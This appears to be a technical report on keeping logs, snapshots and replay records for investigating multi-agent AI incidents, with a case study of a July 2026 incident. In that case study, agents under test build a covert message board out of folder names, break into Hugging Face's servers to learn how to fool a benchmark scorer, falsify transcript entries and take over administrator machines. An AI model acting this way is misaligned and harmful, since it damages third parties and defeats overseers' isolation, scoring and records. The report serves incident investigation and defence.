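The EU's AI Act requires both the company that supplies a high-risk AI system, such as one that helps decide whom to hire, and the company that uses it to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. This applies only to logs under their control, so a company that builds a hiring agent on another company's model would not have to obtain the model provider's logs. The rules also don't require a shared message identifier.

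After a serious incident, the supplier of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule could conflict with ordinary incident response. For example, the Coalition for Secure AI lists returning to an earlier model as a way to contain an incident. The rule covers investigations, so it may not apply to a change made only to stop the harm, but it is safer to keep a copy of the system and inform the authorities first. A hosted model adds another risk, because its provider may change the version behind a general name without knowing about the incident.

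As of December 2026, the log-keeping rules for high-risk systems do not apply, and they will not before December 2027. The ban on altering the system covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until then. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classed under the Act as a systemic risk, have separately had to report serious incidents and document relevant information about them. Under a draft of the accompanying code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues cite, developers would provide the chain of events as far as they can reconstruct it. This duty doesn't cover a company that only deploys agents built on such a model.

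### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Privacy is the strongest reason to limit retention. Prompts may contain medical records, legal advice or unpublished financial results, and every extra copy can leak. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated companies found it difficult to use models with data retention. Some must follow rules about who may see such material.

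But the providers also have reasons to want longer records, as Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that some misuse becomes visible only across many interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required 30-day retention for its most capable models, while OpenAI planned to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data. Anthropic has since developed a way for customers to hold the retained data themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which customers also keep control of the content, and OpenAI receives only a limited signal about the type of risk.

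These arrangements suit a customer investigating its own agents. They are less useful to an outside investigator when that customer is under suspicion, because the customer controls the evidence and the provider has no independent copy. A provider could reduce this problem by keeping each message's identifier, time and hash after deleting its text. The hash would show whether the text the customer later hands over is the text the provider processed. The hash should be computed with a secret key, because otherwise anyone with the hash could guess a short message and check the guess against it.

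Providers withhold reasoning mainly to protect trade secrets, because competitors can train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. Anthropic restricts changes to earlier messages because people found that such changes could make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning. Giving every customer the raw text would defeat this protection, but letting an investigator read the reasoning from one incident on the provider's premises would reveal far less.

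A provider can't hand over a server's memory without exposing other customers' requests. To repeat a calculation exactly, investigators may also need the other requests processed in the same batch. For most incidents, though, they need only the text of the affected calls.

Cost matters least for text, which takes up little space. Customers who hold the data themselves under Anthropic's arrangement pay their cloud company for storage, reading, writing and transfers. Saved containers take up far more space than text, and keeping an old model in service ties up expensive processors. A provider could instead archive a retired model's weights and software, and load them only when investigators need them.

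## Working out an earlier cut from logs

Suppose the buying agent pays 18,000 euros at 14:04 and an alarm goes off at 14:30. A snapshot started at 14:31 records a state that the system could have reached at 14:31 or later. By then the buyer has moved on to other work, its queue has changed, and a sub-agent that checked the invoice has ended. The snapshot may be consistent, but it shows only what came after the payment. The fifth premise, that what the investigator is looking for is still present when recording starts, therefore fails for every temporary state that ended before the alarm.

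The investigator can recover the state at the time of the payment only from logs and snapshots that already existed when the alarm went off, and only if the agents' records are consistent with one another.

### Snapshots, logs or both

Engineers had this problem long before AI agents, whenever a machine crashed in the middle of a long computation and lost its latest state. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, published in 2002, distinguish methods that rely on saved states alone from methods that also log events. An operator of AI agents has similar options:

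| Kept before the incident | What it provides for 14:04 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent snapshot every hour | The state at 14:00 | The payment and everything else after 14:00 |
| A log of every message, model call and tool call | Each logged step up to the payment | Anything nobody logged, such as the memory of programs in the sandbox |
| Both | The state at 14:00 and each logged step after it | Changes in the sandbox after 14:00 that left no entry |

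Combining the two works because a program is predictable most of the time. Elnozahy and colleagues divide its execution into stretches, each starting with an unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message. If the program starts from the same state and receives the same event, the rest of the stretch always runs the same way. The log therefore needs to contain only the unpredictable events. For a scaffold, these are the model's replies, tool results, incoming messages, approvals and timers.

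In pessimistic logging, a program waits until an event's log entry is in safe storage before letting anyone else see the event's effects. In optimistic logging, the program carries on and stores the entry a little later, so a crash can destroy the latest entries after the events they record have affected other programs. Optimistic logging is faster, which mattered for the scientific computations the survey discusses.

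Agents have less reason to avoid waiting for log writes, because they already spend so much time waiting for models. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) found that recording each of an agent's model and tool calls took 23 microseconds, or 0.008% of a 300-millisecond model call. They simulated the model calls, and waiting for storage on another machine would take longer, but still not long compared with a call that lasts seconds or minutes. Waiting matters most before an action outside the system. Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which can't take back money it has dispensed. A scaffold should likewise store a payment order before sending it.

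### Finding the latest consistent cut

Suppose agents A, B and C each write one log entry per model call. The entry contains the call's input, the reply and any messages that the scaffold sent as a result. It also has three counters, in the order A, B, C. The agent's own counter is the entry's number. For each of the other agents, the counter is the number of that agent's latest entry from which this agent has directly received a message. If the logs identify messages, an investigator can work out these counters after the incident.

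A crashed before it stored its fifth entry, so its log ends at the fourth. B's log ends at its seventh entry, [5, 7, 2], and C's at its ninth, [4, 7, 9]. The investigator looks for the latest consistent cut as follows:

1. For each agent, take the last entry before any gap in its log.
2. Check whether each entry's counters refer only to entries that the cut still includes. If one doesn't, move that agent back by one entry.
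3. Repeat until no agent has to move.

| Step | A | B | C | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [4, 2, 5] | [5, 7, 2] | [4, 7, 9] | B's entry needs A's fifth, which is lost |
| B falls back | [4, 2, 5] | [4, 6, 2] | [4, 7, 9] | C's entry needs B's seventh, which is now outside the cut |
| C falls back | [4, 2, 5] | [4, 6, 2] | [3, 6, 8] | None |

The result is the cut (4, 6, 8).

The problem with C's ninth entry appears only after B moves back to an earlier entry, because these counters record only direct messages. A full vector clock would also record indirect influence through other agents. C's ninth entry would then read [5, 7, 9], and the investigator could see at once that it depended on A's lost entry. A single pass through the logs would be enough to work out the cut.

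The procedure always ends, because it only moves agents backwards and the logs are finite. It also goes back no further than necessary. Every entry it removes depends directly or indirectly on a missing entry, so no consistent cut of the surviving entries could include it. Elnozahy and colleagues call the equivalent state of a crashed system the maximum recoverable state.

An engineer restarting the system would discard B's seventh entry and C's ninth. An investigator should keep them, especially if B's seventh entry is the payment. B's log still contains the text of the message it received, with an identifier that attributes the message to A's fifth entry. The investigator can report this as B's account, unconfirmed by any surviving record from A.

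If the logs continue for hours after the harmful act, the latest cut is too late to be useful. The investigator can instead start with the entry for the act and, for every other agent, the last entry timestamped before the act. The agents' clocks may be wrong, so this cut may contain orphans, which are messages it shows as received but not sent. If the log entry for sending an orphan survives, it is better to move the sender's point in the cut forward to include that entry than to move the receiver's point back, because moving the receiver's point back could remove the act from the cut.

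### The domino effect

If an operator kept only snapshots, each agent has to fall back to its previous one, which may be minutes or hours older. This can make other agents fall back too. Suppose the planner and the buyer both start at 13:55 and save their states without coordinating, the planner at 14:00, 14:10 and 14:20, and the buyer at 14:05, 14:15 and 14:25. Between each save and the next, one of them sends the other a message, which arrives within a minute.

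| Planner's state | Buyer's state | Orphan message | Who falls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | 14:25 | Planner's, sent at 14:22 | Buyer |
| 14:20 | 14:15 | Buyer's, sent at 14:17 | Planner |
| 14:10 | 14:15 | Planner's, sent at 14:12 | Buyer |
| 14:10 | 14:05 | Buyer's, sent at 14:07 | Planner |
| 14:00 | 14:05 | Planner's, sent at 14:02 | Buyer |
| 14:00 | 13:55 | Buyer's, sent at 13:57 | Planner |
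| 13:55 | 13:55 | None | Nobody |

Six messages in half an hour have made all six later snapshots unusable in a consistent cut, a problem known as the domino effect. Taking snapshots more often doesn't necessarily help, because the same thing can happen if the agents also exchange messages more often.

The planner's 14:10 snapshot can't be paired with the buyer's 14:05 snapshot, because the planner had already received the buyer's 14:07 message. It can't be paired with the buyer's 14:15 snapshot either, because by then the buyer had received the planner's 14:12 message. These messages form what Elnozahy and colleagues call a Z-cycle, a chain of messages that leads from a saved state back to the same state. They cite a proof that a saved state on a Z-cycle can never belong to a consistent cut made up only of saved states.

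Coordinating the snapshots with markers or with Lai and Yang's colours prevents the domino effect. Logging also prevents it, because the investigator can then reconstruct an agent's state at any log entry instead of only at its snapshots. For example, the investigator could use a log of the messages since 14:10 to reconstruct the planner's state at 14:16 and pair it with the buyer's 14:15 snapshot.

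Even with continuous logs, losing one agent's records limits how much of the other agents' logs a consistent cut can include. If A's whole log disappeared, the cut could not include any entry of B's or C's that came after a message from A. Someone trying to hide an agent's role could therefore remove part of the other agents' history from the cut by deleting only that agent's log, although the other agents' entries would survive as leads.

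### Whether tracing standards record enough

The procedure depends on links from each message sent to its receipt. Many companies already collect such links for ordinary software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, which has a start time, an end time and an identifier. Spans from the same piece of work form a trace.

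According to OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API*, a span has at most one parent (the operation that led to it) and any number of links to other spans. Agents often need the links. If a model call's input contains messages from both A and B, the call has two possible causes, and the scaffold has to record at least one of them as a link. The format can therefore represent happened-before, but only if scaffold developers add all the links.

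OpenTelemetry also has conventions for AI agents. The April 2026 version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the operation type and the provider name in every record of a call to an agent. The agent's identifier is required only when it is available, and the input text only if the operator opts in. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June, and that on 21 August they were still in development and had no official release.

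| The procedure needs | What OpenTelemetry provides |
|---|---|
| The order of one agent's events, with gaps visible | Timestamps, but no running number for each agent |
| A link between each sending and receipt | A parent or link, if the scaffolds pass on the identifiers |
| Every event | Possibly only a sample of the spans |
| The text that the model received | Available if the operator opts in |
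| The version of shared data that an agent read | No standard field |

Sampling is the easiest problem to overlook. Operators often keep only some traces to save storage. This is fine for measuring average response times, but an investigator can't tell whether a missing span was left out of the sample, lost or deleted.

When logs omit data versions, investigators can miss a cause that occurred many steps before the failure. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent reading an outdated memory record at step 3, which causes a failure at step 18. Spans do not show how old the record was when the agent read it.

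In practice, logs often lack the links between agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system whose agents record their model and tool calls with OpenTelemetry. Each agent writes its own log, so to follow a request, an engineer has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. The paper notes that passing the trace's identifiers along with the agents' messages would let an engineer follow the request directly.

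*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that creates one span when an agent sends a message and another when an agent receives it. Both spans contain the message's identifier, a hash of its content, and the names of the sender and the receiver. To record everything the procedure needs, a scaffold would only have to add a running number for each agent. It could also attach a full vector clock to every message, as in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*.

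A complete set of links still doesn't show on whose authority an agent acted. Suppose two managers ask the same buying agent for different purchases at the same time. The trace shows the order of the agent's calls, but not necessarily which manager's request covered a particular payment. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove that if no field records which request an action belongs to, investigators can't work it out afterwards, because the same data fit more than one way of assigning actions to requests. (The two assignments in their worked example are identical when they should differ, but the general proof doesn't depend on the example.) A session number is not a reliable substitute, because a retry may start a new session and a sub-agent may have its own. Mishra and Sharad recommend attaching an identifier for the user's grant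 of authority to every action as it happens, and recording when an agent passes that authority on.

### Replaying recorded replies

The logs may lack part of an agent's state at the consistent cut the investigator has found, such as the variables in its scaffold. The investigator can often reconstruct these by replay, which means rerunning the scaffold with the model's recorded replies instead of calling the model again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the model call as the one unpredictable input that can't be eliminated, so a replay tool has to record the call's output but can rerun the ordinary software around it.

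SymTrace, the replay tool that *Repair or Resample?* introduced in August 2026, works like this:

1. During the original run, it records every model request and reply and every tool call and result. It also records the order of these events and which ones depended on which.
2. It saves them together with the task, the initial state and the configuration.
3. For a replay, it restarts the same multi-agent software. Whenever the software makes a model or tool call, SymTrace compares the call's position and content with the record. If they match, it returns the recorded result. If they don't, it stops the replay.
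4. At a point chosen in advance, it stops supplying recorded results, and the calls go to the live model and tools again. The user can add an instruction at this point to see what changes.

The researchers tested SymTrace on 200 web tasks with three multi-agent systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. They tried to reproduce each failure three times, either by starting the task again or by replaying the run up to the step where it went wrong and continuing live.

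| Result | Starting again | Replay with SymTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure, average over all attempts | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Same failure in all three attempts | 41.42% | 52.43% |

Every replayed step matched the original exactly, but failures still differed because the faulty step itself ran live. In one case, three replays with identical histories led to three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the later one with a "too many requests" error. Replay also had little to hold fixed in most cases, because 71% of failures came after only two or three recorded steps. With at least nine recorded steps, replay's advantage over starting again rose to about 26 percentage points. Another language model judged whether two failures were the same. A check of 72 of its judgments found five errors, all reproductions that it had wrongly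 rejected.

An investigator can avoid this variation by replaying the faulty step from the record too. In Chawla and Koul's tests, full replay of six recorded failures made no model calls and gave identical results in 20 repetitions.

Replay requires the original code and configuration. The scaffold must also behave the same way given the same inputs, so the log must record anything else that affects it, such as the time of day or the order in which it handled two messages. If any of this is missing, the replay may stop at a mismatch or reconstruct the wrong state.

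All the agents in the SymTrace study ran on one computer, so a single recorder could observe the order of events. Agents at several companies have no such recorder, but an investigator can still replay each agent separately up to its point in the cut, because the replay depends only on that agent's own inputs and the order in which they arrived.

Replay has the advantage of not repeating external effects. The buyer's scaffold receives the stored confirmation of the payment, but no money moves. But if the investigator then lets the agent continue live, the agent may look for something that the original run created and the replay did not, such as a file on another company's server. *Repair or Resample?* therefore limits its guarantee to cases where someone has reset, isolated or restored the relevant outside state.

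### What a replay proves and what a fresh run proves

A successful replay shows that the scaffold's code can produce the recorded actions from only the recorded inputs and replies. Suppose the buyer's model ordered a payment of 1,800 euros, but the bank received an order for 18,000. If the replay also produces an order for 18,000, the fault is in the scaffold. If it produces 1,800, the investigator ran different code from that used in the incident, the log is wrong or incomplete, or something changed the order after it left the scaffold.

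Replay does not prove that the model wrote the recorded reply, because the scaffold would process a forged reply in the log the same way.

A fresh run calls the model again, so it shows how the model can behave when it receives that input. Many fresh runs show how often it behaves that way, but none of them can establish what it did on the day of the incident. If the buyer refuses to pay in a fresh run, the log of the original payment may still be accurate. The SymTrace study also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, with the same configuration and a temperature of zero, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

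Fresh runs can also make a repair look more effective than it is. One CrewAI run failed to find out how often it snows in Chicago on New Year's Eve because the pages it extracted did not contain the data. A fresh run gave the correct rate of 30%, but the data were still missing, and the output included a note that the answer relied on general historical patterns. Across 536 failed cases, starting again up to three times produced an accepted answer in 6.90%. Replaying each run once up to a suspicious step and adding a specific instruction there succeeded in 20.15%. Doing the same at a random step, without evidence of what had gone wrong, succeeded in 3.73%, so the gain did not come from replay alone.

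An expert who uses fresh runs has to decide how to handle tool calls. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, which uses frozen data or a fixed rule for responses. In a live rerun, the result may change because the agent behaved differently or because the tools returned something different. In a controlled replay, the agent may make a tool call that it didn't make originally, so the expert needs a rule for such calls before starting. *Causal Agent Replay* also recommends reporting how often the agent's replayed actions matched the recorded ones, instead of just calling the run reproducible.

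Investigators can also mix recorded and live steps to test a safeguard. Chawla and Koul supplied the recorded replies but ran the tools with new code. They deliberately broke the tools' safeguards in various ways, and their tests caught every version that would have let the recorded unsafe action through. Tests that took every tool result from the record caught none, because the new code never ran.

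### Logs that agents cannot rewrite

A forged reply replays without a mismatch, so the log itself needs protection. The altered transcripts in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident show that investigators can't assume a log is intact. The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to storage on another machine, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The agents' tools should have no access to that storage. An agent that takes control of its scaffold could still send false entries, but it couldn't alter the ones already stored.

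A chain of hashes, like the one that links container snapshots, can reveal changes if the storage fails or someone bypasses it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, compute the hash of entry *k* as

h(*k*) = H(h(*k* − 1) ‖ s(*k*) ‖ t(*k*) ‖ H(c(*k*))),

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins values together, and s, t and c are the entry's sequence number, type and content. Changing any earlier entry changes every later hash. A participant that signs h(*k*) therefore commits itself to its whole log up to that point.

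PeerReview uses such logs to hold participants accountable even when different organisations run them and don't trust each other. If the planner and the buyer used it, a message would travel like this:

1. The planner's scaffold logs the message. It then sends the message with the entry's sequence number, the previous hash and its signature on the new hash.
2. The buyer's scaffold recomputes the new hash from the message and checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, it discards the message. Otherwise, it logs the receipt together with the signature.
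3. The buyer's scaffold sends back an acknowledgment with a signed hash of its own log.

Each side now has proof that the other logged the message. If the planner's operator later deletes the entry, the buyer's copy of the signature exposes the deletion.

A participant could still keep two logs and show each partner a different one. To prevent this, each participant has other participants as witnesses. They collect its signed hashes and check that they all belong to a single chain. The witnesses also replay the log with a trusted copy of the participant's software and compare the results.

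PeerReview guarantees that if a participant breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest participant, even through a chain of messages, the honest participants will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one faulty participant in that chain. They need proof to expose a participant, but they suspect one when it has not answered and stop when it does. No honest participant is ever exposed or remains suspected forever.

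Signed messages could also extend the cut (4, 6, 8). If A had signed its message to B and included the number of the entry it came from, B's log would prove that A's fifth entry existed and contained that message. A's fifth entry happened before B's seventh and C's ninth, so it can't depend on them or on anything later. Everything it could depend on is therefore in the surviving logs. The investigator could move the cut forward to (5, 7, 9), although A's fifth model input and the rest of its reply would still be lost.

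The guarantee has limits that matter for agents:

- **Collusion:** If the planner sends the buyer an illicit instruction and both leave it out of their logs, no honest participant has a signature for it. Others can detect the fault only if it shows in messages that honest participants receive.
- **False inputs:** Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A signature proves who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was true when signed.
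- **Dishonest witnesses:** If a participant and all its witnesses are faulty, its faults may go undetected.
- **Unpredictable behaviour:** The witnesses' replay works only if the software always responds to the same inputs in the same way, which hosted models generally don't.

If PeerReview were used with agents, its witnesses could treat the model's replies as recorded inputs and check only the scaffold. But the scaffold could then invent a reply before signing the log entry. If the model's provider signed each reply together with a hash of the request, the scaffold could not forge a reply without the provider's help.

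If PeerReview has to detect every fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of participants, which limits it to a few hundred participants. If a small chance of missing a fault is acceptable, the number of messages grows only logarithmically, which makes far larger systems possible. The signed hashes are small, at 156 bytes each in the 2007 version.

A record from outside the scaffold can also expose false entries. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that an application's own trace may record what a tool was supposed to do without establishing that the tool did it. The operating system can observe the actual effect, such as a changed file, but not which task it belonged to. *AgentLoupe* (2026) links effects to tasks by reading prompts and replies as they pass through the computer's encryption software. It gives each exchange with the model an identifier and attaches that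 identifier to the processes, files and network connections the agent then uses. If one agent writes a file and another reads it days later, the identifier can link the write to the read, even if neither scaffold logged the connection. With such a record, an investigator could find the buyer's connection to the bank at 14:04 even if the buyer's own log contained no payment, provided that the agent had not gained control of the operating system as well.

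## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had taken a consistent snapshot of the agents, so investigators worked from transcripts and from a copy of the agents' messages made a week after the attack. The incident therefore shows what investigators can learn from ordinary records and where a snapshot would have helped.

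The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices.

### What happened

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. An agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation in its own sandbox. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

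The sandboxes shared one server, called Artifactory, for installing software. On 8 July, agents discovered that they could create folders there whose names other agents could read, so they wrote messages as folder names. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the server, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

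METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so they could fool it. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Many agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

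### The surviving records

| Record | What METR's team had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | A copy from 20 July with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files | Messages sent by other routes, and any entries deleted before the copy |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the full reasoning text | Times of single actions, and parts lost through resets and early cut-offs |
| Main model | No access | Any way to test how it responds to a changed input |

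These records are better than most investigators could expect. For example, a customer of a hosted model would not have received the raw reasoning. But the records have gaps that matter for consistency.

The agents' containers sometimes crashed and reset. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the recent part of its transcript and memory, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found its own messages and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Crash-recovery methods are designed to prevent this kind of inconsistency. METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

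Other transcripts end too early. In one case, a program an agent had left running in the background posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's last transcript entry. Agents had also falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests.

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, so METR's team couldn't rerun an agent's decision to join the attack with and without a particular message from the board. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had powered only about one in twenty of the agents.

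The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol mainly to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check by hand. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR could not rule out deliberate deception by the model, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

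### Reconstructing the times

Each transcript lists an agent's actions in order but gives only approximate times for its start and end. To date the actions, METR's team looked for places where the agent had learned the real time, for example from a command that prints the date. They spread the steps between two such places evenly. If a transcript shows 14:00 at one point and 14:30 thirty steps later, the tenth step is dated 14:10. This estimate is wrong if the agent spent twenty of those minutes on the first step.

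The team tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together, which makes them easy to estimate.

OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times the team had read directly from the transcript were correct to within a few seconds, and the ten it had estimated were correct to within a few minutes. METR warns that estimates far from any known time may be off by hours.

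An error of a few minutes matters little in a chart of the week's activity, but it makes it hard to tell what caused an action. The board received about ten messages a minute on average, so an error of three minutes either way spans about 60 messages. To establish what an agent had read before it acted, METR's team instead relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

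### Tracing 100 messages

To check how complete the transcripts were, the team randomly sampled 100 messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files. For each message, an analysis agent searched the transcripts for the action that had written it.

This is a search for orphan messages, although METR does not use the term, with the board as one of the participants. The board's copy records when each message arrived, and the author's transcript should show it being sent. A message is an orphan if no transcript shows it being sent.

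For 93 of the 100 messages, the search found the action that wrote the message. For another six, it found only the agent that had probably written the message, either directly or through a program. Some of these six came from periods that a reset had erased, and others were written after the agent's transcript ended. The search found no agent for the remaining message.

From these results, METR concluded that the agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the dataset captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The first figure is the share of messages whose author has a transcript in the dataset, and the second is the share of the agents' actions on the board that their transcripts still contain.

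With 99 authors found in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 95% to almost 100%. With 93 actions found, it runs from about 86% to 97%. The sample alone therefore doesn't quite justify "well over 95%".

The records do not form a consistent cut by the strict definition. If 7% of the roughly 63,000 messages are orphans, that is about 4,400 messages. To get a consistent cut, an investigator would have to end the board's record before its first orphan. If orphans were spread evenly, the first would on average be about the fourteenth message, so the cut would exclude almost the whole incident. It is more useful to keep the later messages and mark the orphans as unconfirmed by their authors' records.

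The name on an orphan may not be its author's, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted as another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total.

The test was most valuable on the team's second visit, when it failed. The team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them.

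Most of the attack's participants were thus missing from the first dataset, but nothing in the transcripts showed this. OpenAI then searched that week's ExploitGym transcripts for all that mentioned the board's address and messages on it, and provided 1,196. The team used these to reconstruct the large joint projects on the board and discovered the falsified entries.

### Changes to the board after the attack

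The tracing test starts from messages on the board, so it can't detect deleted messages. METR's team searched the transcripts for attempts to edit or delete messages and found some, but none that succeeded. They consider it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, partly because the agents had little reason to.

METR's team could not rule out that agents had changed messages on the board, because OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. Agents had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory on 13 July, and by 19 July they had administrator permissions on the machines that ran it, which probably made changing messages fairly easy. The team had no transcripts from the takeover of those machines, so it could not check whether agents had done this.

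For the week of the attack, it would help to search in the opposite direction, by taking each post recorded in a transcript and looking for it on the board. METR's team compiled a list of messages from the transcripts for another purpose. It contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, far more than the board, which the team attributes mostly to posts that had failed, for example because they were too long, and partly to duplicates. To find deletions, an investigator would have to identify posts that Artifactory had confirmed but that are missing from the copy. A tamper-evident log of Artifactory's requests, stored on a machine the agents could not reach, would have shown more directly whether posts had been deleted.

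Agents had exchanged messages through files on Artifactory since May. This earlier board disappeared on 6 July, when OpenAI rebuilt the server to contain a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that clearing the board was a side effect. The technical report adds that responders had preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may still exist. METR's team saw only one transcript from before the rebuild.

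### OpenAI's report and the limits on access

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as METR's. It covers a longer period, from April to late July, and concentrates on how the agents broke into each system, while METR concentrates on what they wrote and why they acted. Where the two overlap, their times can be compared:

| Event | METR | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first use folder names as a board, 8 July | About 23:00 | 16:01 |
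| An agent finds and shares Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The last three rows agree well, but the agreement is not fully independent evidence because METR took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. The first row differs by seven hours, probably because OpenAI's 16:01 is the time of a test folder and METR's 23:00 is the time of the first message. According to METR, the agent that started the board posted its first message seven hours after discovering that it could create folders.

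Other differences are harder to explain. For 10 July, METR mentions two working credentials and OpenAI mentions 14. OpenAI also reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, whereas METR found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI had provided. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different log from those transcripts. The METR team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about it.

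Soon after the incident, on 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report. When the report appeared, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) criticised it for leaving out the agents' prompt, their real messages, and any code. OpenAI's shorter account, published the same day as the report, does quote some messages and reasoning. METR describes the task instructions but does not reproduce them.

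The fullest list of the investigators' own restrictions comes from METR:

- OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response were out of scope.
- The team could request datasets but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty.

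METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its team acknowledges that some drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also praise OpenAI for sharing so much data.

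The tracing test offers some protection against selective disclosure. To hide an agent that had posted on the board, OpenAI would have had to withhold the agent's transcript and delete its messages, and other agents' transcripts might still contain replies to them. The test does not protect against the omission of an agent that only read the board, or of anything outside the agreed dates. The restrictions therefore limit what anyone outside OpenAI can know about the attack's origins and aftermath more than they weaken METR's account of the week of the attack.

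### A snapshot on 11 July

Neither investigation considered what a snapshot would have changed, so the following is this report's own analysis. Suppose OpenAI had built a snapshot algorithm into its scaffolds, and someone had started it at 16:00 on 11 July, seven minutes before agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server.

The snapshot would have saved every transcript as it stood that afternoon, safe from later resets and cut-offs. It would not have restored what earlier resets had erased, and two of the largest waves of resets had come the night before. It would also have captured pending tool calls and the memory of the agents' containers, including background programs whose later actions do not appear in any transcript. All eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early on 12 July, so the snapshot might have been the last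 chance to record their full state.

But the snapshot would have missed the board. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, so the official list of channels between them would have been empty. No markers would have passed between agents, and a central program would have had to signal each scaffold to record. An empty list also rules out orphans, so any set of recordings would have passed the test for a consistent cut.

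If the first agent's scaffold had recorded at 16:00 and the second's at 16:10, for example, the second agent's record might have shown it running a command on Hugging Face's server by a method that the first agent had posted on the board after 16:00. An investigator without the board's contents could conclude that the second agent had invented the method.

People at OpenAI knew that agents could communicate this way. One team had noticed activity on a message board in late May, and on 27 June responders linked an alert to agents using Artifactory as a board and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. But the leaders of the response to the July outage were not aware of the board's existence or significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. If a list made in July had left out the board, the cause would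 have been as much a failure to pass on information as a failure to detect the channel.

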